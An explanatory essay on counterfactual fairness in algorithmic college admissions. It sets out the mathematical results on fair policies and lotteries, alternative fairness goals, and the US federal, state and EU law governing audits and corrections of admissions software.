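Suppose the college gives Black applicants with honours its highest chance of admission. To be counterfactually fair, that chance must equal their white twins' chance, which is 70% of the chance for white applicants with honours plus 30% of the chance for white applicants without. Neither of those chances can exceed the highest, so their weighted average can equal it only if both do. All white applicants therefore have the highest chance, and Black applicants without honours must have it too, because their twins are white. The same argument works whichever group starts with the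 highest chance, so everyone must have the same chance.

In general, let $d(x)$ be the chance of admission for file $x$, and let $x^*$ be a file with the highest chance. The criterion requires

$$d(x^*) = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{race } a'} d(x)\, P\big(\text{twin's file is } x \mid X = x^*\big)$$

If every file of race $a'$ is possible for the twin, every term has positive weight, so each $d(x)$ on the right must equal $d(x^*)$. Anyone of another race has a twin of race $a'$ and so has the same chance. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for any finite set of possible files. If a file also contains something that race does not affect, the policy can depend only on that. For instance, a college that recorded age could admit people by age but not by test score.

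The same argument applies to FairLearning. The Black applicant with honours has a score of 67.5%, but her twin's expected score is 65.4%, because the twin might not have honours. A prediction based on her true preparation would be fair, but the college has to estimate that preparation from a file that race affected.

The difficulty arises partly because the comparison keeps the applicant's actual honours but redraws her twin's luck. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* redraws the luck for both and requires only that people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of predictions under each race. In the honours example, a college could meet that weaker standard by admitting 96% of Black applicants with honours, 16% of Black applicants without, 80% of white applicants with honours and no white applicants without. A strongly prepared applicant of either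 race would then have a 64% chance of admission, and a weakly prepared one 32%. But those equal chances would hold only before anyone knew who had earned honours, and a rejected applicant is likely to ask about her actual record.

### Fixed differences and separate cut-offs

The proof fails if an applicant's file determines the twin's file exactly. Suppose that race changes everyone's test score by the same number of points, $c$. Each applicant then has only one possible twin, and the college can satisfy the criterion with two cut-offs $c$ points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues state this exception. Alicia's equations are an example of it, which is why her college could use cut-offs 180 points apart. The theorem about Pareto dominance does not cover this case either, because it assumes that an applicant's score does not determine the twin's score.

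In the simulation, the lottery depends on a single term, $EM$, in the equation for test scores. Moving an applicant from the disadvantaged group to the other group raises both opportunity ($E$) and preparation ($M$) by 1, which raises the test score by $9 + E + M$ points. That is 9 points for someone with the disadvantaged group's average opportunity and preparation, and 11 for someone one point higher on each. The college can't see $E$ or $M$, so it can't tell how many points to add. Without the $EM$ term, the difference would be 8 points for everybody, and cut-offs 8 points apart would pass.

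Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant differences unrealistic, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways. They are probably right, but the criterion does not require constant differences. If race changed applicants' scores by different amounts but left everyone's rank the same, each applicant would still have exactly one twin, and cut-offs at the same rank in each group would satisfy the criterion.

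Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, show how easily this escape fails. In their example, a grade reflects ability, a fixed effect of group membership and a random error that may differ between the two worlds. If the correlation between the errors in the two worlds is less than 1, the only counterfactually fair policy based on grades and group membership is to treat everyone alike. Whether the criterion permits cut-offs or requires a lottery therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

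The college has to replace cut-offs with a lottery because the criterion demands exact equality. If the correlation in Alicia's pool were 0.99, the repaired cut-offs would give about 2% of applicants a different decision from their twins, and at 0.9 about 7%. A college that could tolerate those rates would not need a lottery. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, maintain that the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate criteria. That is plausible for the loss of graduates or diversity, because a relaxed criterion still restricts the college's choice, but less convincing for the lottery.

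### Predictions and decisions

In a 2024 reply to other critics, Silva argues that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that a college can consider other things when it turns predictions into decisions. It might predict each applicant's first-year average fairly, then reserve some places for students from poor families. Predictions can be made for one applicant at a time, but places are limited, so offers depend on who else applied, which the original criterion was not designed to handle.

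Nilforoshan and colleagues explicitly apply the criterion to decisions. They had some reason to, because Kusner and colleagues had described it as a test of decisions and gave granting a loan as an example of $\hat{Y}$. Silva concedes that he and his co-authors used the two words interchangeably in their abstract.

The distinction answers part of the objection, because a college that starts from fair predictions can pursue diversity afterwards and need not end up with the policy in the simulation. But the proof of the lottery also holds if $d(x)$ is a predicted grade instead of a chance of admission. If the twin's file is uncertain in the way the proof requires, an exactly fair prediction calculated from race and test score is the same for every applicant, so the college can't use it to rank them. Silva's reply therefore still requires fixed differences, a tolerance or some information that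 race did not affect.

Silva also objects to training software on a college's past decisions, the method used to build GRADE. He doubts the value of imitating biased decisions, even after correcting them for fairness. Past decisions may also come from many officers who contradicted one another, and nobody knows which rejected applicants would have succeeded. Graduation or first-year grades would at least give the software a target separate from the college's own admissions decisions, although the college could observe them only for students it admitted.

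### Changing the goal instead of constraining the policy

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that the college decide how much it values graduation and diversity, then choose the policy with the best expected results. They do not specify how large the diversity bonus should be. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts their finding and proposes measuring a policy's effects on people against a baseline world, a standard that many efficient policies can meet. Zhang and colleagues (2026) still favour the original criterion for admissions because it corrects for the barriers each applicant faced, to the extent that the assumed causal graph includes them.

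Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to set the bonus. The college first names the features it considers a legitimate basis for decisions. It then adjusts its goal until knowing an applicant's race, in addition to those features, would no longer help it reach that goal. They tried this on a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants to a mathematics department, a third of them from a minority group. The department admits half the applicants and wants as many graduates as possible. With the mathematics test as the legitimate feature, the department has to subtract 0.07 graduates from its total for each majority student it admits.

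| | Original goal | Adjusted goal |
|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The department graduates 97 fewer students overall but 394 more from the minority group. Because it still ranks applicants within each group by their chance of graduating, it avoids the kind of waste that Nilforoshan and colleagues found. The result depends on which feature the department calls legitimate. If it had chosen graduation itself, it would not have needed to adjust anything. This method also doesn't compare an applicant with a twin, so the college can't use it to assure Alicia that it would have made the same decision if she were white.

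### Whether admission helps the student

Silva questions his own criterion, which bases a fair prediction on what applicants would have achieved if they were of another race. They will still attend college as members of their actual race, and if the disadvantage that lowered their test scores continues after they enrol, admission may not benefit them.

Suppose Alicia has a 65% chance of graduating from the college and her white twin has an 80% chance. If a quarter of the pool is Black, the averaging method gives them both a score of 76%, which is 11 points above Alicia's actual chance. Whether she should want the place depends on her alternatives. If her chance of a degree elsewhere is 55%, admission helps her even though the prediction was too high. If it is 75%, she may be better off there, at least for graduating. A college that predicts only how students will do on its own campus can't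 tell these cases apart.

The simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that admission raises everyone's chance of graduating, from 38% to 50% for someone with the disadvantaged group's average preparation. In the model by Jørgensen and colleagues, however, the adjusted goal admits 2,057 more minority students but produces only 394 more minority graduates, or about one for every five extra students admitted. The model is invented and does not include what happens to people the department rejects, but a real college would need to know both figures before calling such a policy a benefit.

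Equal decisions may also be incompatible with equal results. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers policies that give applicant and twin both the same decision and the same expected outcome. No such policy exists if one of the two would do better than the other whether both were admitted or both rejected. Suppose Alicia's chance of a degree is 65% if admitted and 50% if rejected, and her twin's chances are 80% and 60%. If they have the same chance of admission, Alicia is less likely to graduate, whatever that chance is. To close the gap while still giving them equal decisions, the college would have to change what happens to Alicia after she enrols.

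Silva gives a similar answer, supported by argument rather than data. An admissions officer who has seen disadvantaged students struggle may be assuming, in thinking it kinder to reject them, that the student must bear the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could cover some of the financial risk, and universities could make it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme. He also suggests that a college first use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair predictions. The screening would bring back some of the original unfairness. If the college turned away everyone with less than a 40% chance of graduating, it would reject a Black applicant because of her race if she had a 35% chance but would have had a 50% chance had she been white.

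## What the law requires and permits

Neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a college to test how its decision about an applicant would change if the applicant's race were different. American courts do ask whether race changed the outcome when someone alleges racial discrimination, but they look at the direct effect of race. A college can therefore fail a counterfactual fairness audit without violating federal law, and some ways of correcting the failure would probably be illegal under that law.

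### The comparison a court makes

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996, available on FindLaw), a federal appeals court wrote that employment discrimination cases depend on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different "and everything else had remained the same". Cathy Carson, a white probationary employee, believed that the company should have dismissed a Black co-worker instead of her. She lost because she had too little evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal.

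In the judges' example, an employer keeps Black workers who rank in the top quarter of its staff and white workers who rank in the top half, so it dismisses a Black worker at the 60th percentile and keeps a white worker with the same rank. The judges called this race discrimination and said that hiring another Black person later would not undo it, because the law protects persons, not classes. They kept the dismissed worker's rank fixed, as an auditor keeps the test score fixed when measuring a direct effect, and did not ask whether the worker would have ranked higher as a white person.

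*Carson* was decided under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Title VI of the same Act covers programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American colleges, and courts often apply reasoning from Title VII cases to Title VI claims. The trial court in the Harvard case similarly excluded the effects of race on the materials applicants submitted.

Alicia's software passes this test because it never receives her race. The test does not address her complaint, which is that other things would also have been different if her race were different.

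A Title VI claim also requires proof of intent. A Department of Justice (2025) rule, discussed below, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI "prohibits only intentional discrimination". Intent and a direct effect of race can each occur without the other. If St George's had been an American college and had penalised applicants from certain London schools to keep out ethnic minority pupils, it would have discriminated intentionally, even though swapping the name on an application would have changed nothing. Finding that a signal swap changes no decisions therefore does not prove that a college has complied with the law.

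A language model may score Black names lower even though nobody intended it to. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, describes a worry among legal scholars that an employer who relies on such a system may escape liability for intentional discrimination, because the system finds correlations without animus. A college that learned of the name effect from an audit and kept using the software could no longer call the effect an accident, but a court would still have to decide whether keeping the software amounted to intent.

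### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and its companion case against the University of North Carolina, the Supreme Court held both universities' race-conscious admissions programmes unlawful. North Carolina is a public university, so the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds it directly. Harvard is private but accepts federal money, so the Court applied the same standard to it through Title VI.

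Under strict scrutiny, an institution that classifies people by race must show that it has a compelling reason and that the classification is necessary. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court majority found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It also found that the admissions programmes used race as a negative for some applicants, relied on racial stereotypes and had no logical end point.

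The Court allows a university to consider what an applicant writes about how race affected his or her life, as long as the university ties any credit to a quality or ability that this particular applicant would bring. For instance, an applicant who overcame discrimination can get credit for courage. Universities may not use essays to rebuild the system that the Court struck down.

The law permits software that scores essays to give a higher mark for perseverance, but not for revealing the writer's race. An auditor will find it hard to tell which of these raised the mark when the whole essay is about race.

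The distinction also matters for counterfactual twins. The causal model assigns Alicia 180 points of disadvantage because that is its estimate for every Black applicant, and the calculation uses nothing she wrote about her own life. A court that follows the 2023 ruling would probably see this as judging her by her race rather than her experience. If she wrote an essay about the advanced courses her school lacked, an admissions officer could lawfully make some of the same allowance.

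### Collecting race for an audit

To measure any effect of race, an auditor must know applicants' race or assign it in a test. Legal scholar Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this is lawful. She writes that private and government decision-makers collect demographic information so routinely that hardly anyone challenges it. In her view, the law restricts uses of race that amount to treating individuals differently or classifying them, but doesn't forbid being conscious of race.

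In 2025 the Department of Education began to demand admissions data by race from colleges. One of the main purposes of collecting such data is to find patterns that suggest unlawful discrimination, as District Judge F. Dennis Saylor explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He blocked the survey for some colleges, but on other grounds. The federal government's own conduct therefore supports the case for colleges examining their own software, which has the same purpose.

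The Department of Justice takes a less favorable view of audits in its 2025 rule, objecting that fear of liability for unequal results pushes institutions to pay for impact analyses, to think about race in advance and perhaps to use it to change the results. This is an argument against requiring colleges to run such analyses, and it does not make voluntary ones unlawful. It does show that the legal risk begins when someone acts on the findings.

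A college can lower that risk by giving the race field to the auditor and withholding it from the classifier and the admissions readers. A signal swap on invented applications is safer because it involves no decision about a real person. A plaintiff or a federal investigator may later ask for the results.

### Whether a corrected classifier discriminates

The hardest question is whether a college may build a classifier that adjusts for the effects of race. When Alicia's college ranked applicants against the average for their own race, the cut-off became 2,547 for Black applicants and 2,727 for white ones. Here is how two files would fare before and after:

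| Total on file | Original cut-off, either race | Repaired, Black applicant | Repaired, white applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,580 (Alicia's) | reject | admit | reject |
| 2,700 | admit | admit | reject |

The original software passes the court's test in *Carson* but fails counterfactual fairness. The repaired version satisfies counterfactual fairness under the assumed causal model, but it fails the court's test because a white applicant with 2,700 points can say that the college would have admitted a Black applicant with the same file, which is the comparison a court makes. Wang and colleagues found the same conflict between their two criteria, but here failing the court's test carries legal liability.

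Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or setting different cut-offs by race. Bent cites a ruling that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, or equalising the average scores of racial groups, would violate this ban. He imagines a city whose written test predicts well for white firefighters and poorly for others, while its field test does the reverse. The city still may not weight the two tests differently by race, even if doing so would make its predictions more accurate.

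The 1991 ban on separate test cut-offs by race does not cover admissions. But a college that used them would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, it is hard to see what compelling reason it could give.

Scholars disagree about how many other repairs face the same obstacle. Bent considered it unclear whether employers could defend race-aware algorithms under affirmative action law. Kim objects that this approach assumes that taking race into account to remove a bias discriminates against white people. She thinks a court should first ask whether a particular step treats anyone differently because of race, and demand a justification only if it does. Because the Supreme Court has made that justification so difficult, most of a college's freedom now depends on the answer to Kim's question.

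Her main argument is that no single correct model exists before someone considers race. Developers choose the data, the outcome to predict and the features, and several models can perform equally well while ranking individuals differently. An applicant therefore can't claim to have lost a place they would have won under the "true" model. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports her premise, since the results of 31% of applicants depended on which version of the model the university happened to train.

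The argument does not cover every repair, and Kim doesn't say it does. An applicant can complain of losing a place because of race without being entitled to that place. The white applicant with 2,700 points has a complaint even if another reasonable model would have rejected that file, because this model would admit a Black applicant with the same file.

The argument is stronger for changes that apply the same rule to everyone. A college might train its software to predict graduation instead of past committee decisions, or gather better data on schools that send few applicants. Kim counts correcting data and redefining the problem among the steps that do not discriminate. If Alicia's college dropped the test score and ranked applicants by grades alone, race would still affect her rank through her grades, but no applicant's result would depend on the race recorded in the file.

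A college's motive for changing a feature could still create legal risk. The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance to recipients of federal funds treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if the institution picks it as a substitute for race. Appeals courts have been more permissive. They upheld new neutral admissions criteria at selective public schools in Virginia and Boston over objections that the criteria were meant to change the racial mix, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. A college that changes a feature because the feature measures ability badly is in a stronger legal position than one that tries features until the admitted class has the racial mix it wants.

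Some methods fall between these cases because they need an applicant's race when they make a prediction but use it to correct an error. FairLearning uses race to infer background variables, and the averaging method uses it to construct the twin. Kim wrote in 2022, before the Supreme Court's ruling, that there are strong arguments that some predictions of this kind are not discriminatory. A college that relied on those arguments now would be taking a considerable risk.

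### Changing decisions after a failed audit

Changing a rule before anyone applies is legally safer than changing results once the college knows who would gain. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because it feared liability for their racially unequal effect. As Bent recounts, the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination because of race. To discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose a lawsuit over the exam's effect.

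*Ricci* is an employment case, but under its reasoning, colleges have a weaker defense for discarding results than employers do. Title VII still lets workers sue over a test's unequal effects, so an employer may face a real liability. Federal agencies have now removed the corresponding rules under Title VI, so a college no longer faces the liability that might have justified discarding its results.

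The college's legal options depend on what the audit found. Suppose a signal swap shows that the software takes 15 points off every application with a non-European name. The college can remove the penalty and rescore all the files. Some decisions will change, and most of the applicants who benefit will belong to minority groups, but the same rule will apply to every file. Under the 2023 ruling, an institution may also have a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

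If the college has already sent offers, it could keep them and also admit the applicants whose new scores clear the cut-off, so that nobody loses a place because of the correction.

Alicia's case is different because the software applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. If the college admitted her because her white twin would have got in, it would be using her race to decide her application. It could reread her file and every file within 90 points of the cut-off to look for hardship that the software missed. This review would have to be open to white applicants in similar circumstances. It might help Alicia, but it would not achieve counterfactual fairness, because it would be based on what her file shows about her life rather than on the estimated effect of her race.

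### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Until recently, federal rules under Title VI also barred funding recipients from using criteria that had a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, even if the effect was unintended. Like the total effect, disparate impact can occur when software never receives an applicant's race, so software that admitted 2% of Black applicants and 22% of white ones could violate the rules. But disparate impact compares groups rather than the same applicant under two races, and an institution could defend a disparity by showing that it needed the criterion.

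After *Sandoval*, individuals could not sue under these rules, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. The Department of Justice removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations on 10 December 2025. It also removed a provision under which recipients could, and sometimes had to, use race to overcome such effects. A college might once have cited that provision in defence of a repair. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* that the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims.

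The Department of Education (2026), which oversees most colleges' compliance, then issued a rule effective 24 July. In *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) wrote that the department's Office for Civil Rights will now pursue only claims of intentional discrimination, and that they expected a legal challenge to the rule. Alicia can therefore no longer ask the office to act on the software's unequal results alone, though those results can still serve as evidence of intent, together with other facts.

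In November the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, some of them on race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026). The departments describe the documents as "no longer enforceable" (Walsh, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*, 2026). Guidance only explains how an agency reads the law, so Title VI has not changed.

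Federal officials are meanwhile looking for discrimination in favour of Black and Hispanic applicants. Their main tool was to be the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), a compulsory survey of selective four-year colleges. According to Saylor, it requires colleges to report the numbers of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex, broken down further by test scores, grades, family income and parents' education, for the current year and the previous six. It also covers new students' merit and need-based aid. The department said it might use the answers to decide where to enforce the law.

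Such tables would make it possible to compare the admission rates of Black, white and Asian American applicants in the same band of test scores, as the government did at Yale. This is a rough check for a direct effect of race, because it holds only one or two facts fixed and leaves out essays, recommendations and everything else in the file. A gap would therefore be a reason to investigate a college, but not proof that it discriminated.

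Saylor found in April 2026 that the department could lawfully collect the data but had probably acted unlawfully in rushing the survey out to meet a 120-day presidential deadline. Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026) reports that he excused public institutions in 17 states from the survey and, later that month, 178 more colleges. Alonso's *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (2026) cites research by the Urban Institute and the Association for Institutional Research showing that fewer than one in five institutions had all the data the survey required. An auditor who needs several years of complete files may also find data missing.

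The Justice Department has also sought records about individual applicants, which would support a much better analysis, and it sued Harvard for them in February 2026. Quinn (2026), in *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed*, reports that a judge dismissed the suit on 2 November because the government had not shown that it completed the required steps before suing. The judge did not decide whether Harvard discriminates or whether it must eventually hand over the data, and the department plans to file again. The department has accused other colleges too. Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026) lists them, and George Washington University was the latest addition at the end of August.

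Scholarships restricted to one race are in a similar position. They fail a signal swap by design, because changing the applicant's race changes their eligibility. The 2023 ruling concerned admissions, but the Justice Department's 2025 guidance lists race-based scholarships as an example of unlawful discrimination. Klein (2026) reports in *Trump Extends Anti-DEI Push to Private Schools, Eyeing Their Tax-Exempt Status* that the Internal Revenue Service has gone further by proposing to revoke the tax-exempt status of private schools that prefer racial minorities in admissions or scholarships. None of this applies to an award like Simone's, which gives points for need to applicants of every race.

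### State laws and the EU AI Act

Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out that state civil rights laws remain in force. Some reach further than Title VI now does. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local bodies from using criteria that have a racially discriminatory effect, in wording close to the old federal rules, and allows individuals to sue. An applicant to a public university in Illinois could bring the kind of claim that federal agencies have stopped pursuing.

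A few states have also passed laws on automated decisions that cover education. Colorado's 2024 statute counted decisions about enrolment and educational opportunity as consequential. It required anyone using AI to make those decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. It exempted systems used solely for self-testing to find or prevent discrimination, which would have protected an audit. Legislators then postponed the start to June 2026 and took up proposals to replace the law, so a college in Colorado has to check which version applies.

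California's privacy regulations also cover automated decisions about enrolment. From January 2027, businesses must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations do not apply to public or non-profit colleges. Texas bars the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. None of these three laws requires comparing the same applicant under two races.

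In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. The Act does not list scholarships, though a separate entry on public benefits might cover some state grants. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. They may process data on racial origin for this purpose if nothing less intrusive would work, and must then delete it. The Act does not require a particular fairness measure, so counterfactual twins are optional.

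These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in March 2026 the Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. A university should confirm that the amendment is in force before it relies on the extra time.

European discrimination law applies to admissions whether or not a university uses AI. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical applicant, but that applicant must be in a comparable situation, so the rest of the file stays fixed, much as in *Carson*. The directive also bars indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin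 at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A European university that used the software from Alicia's case might therefore have to justify relying on the test score, even though the software never received her race.
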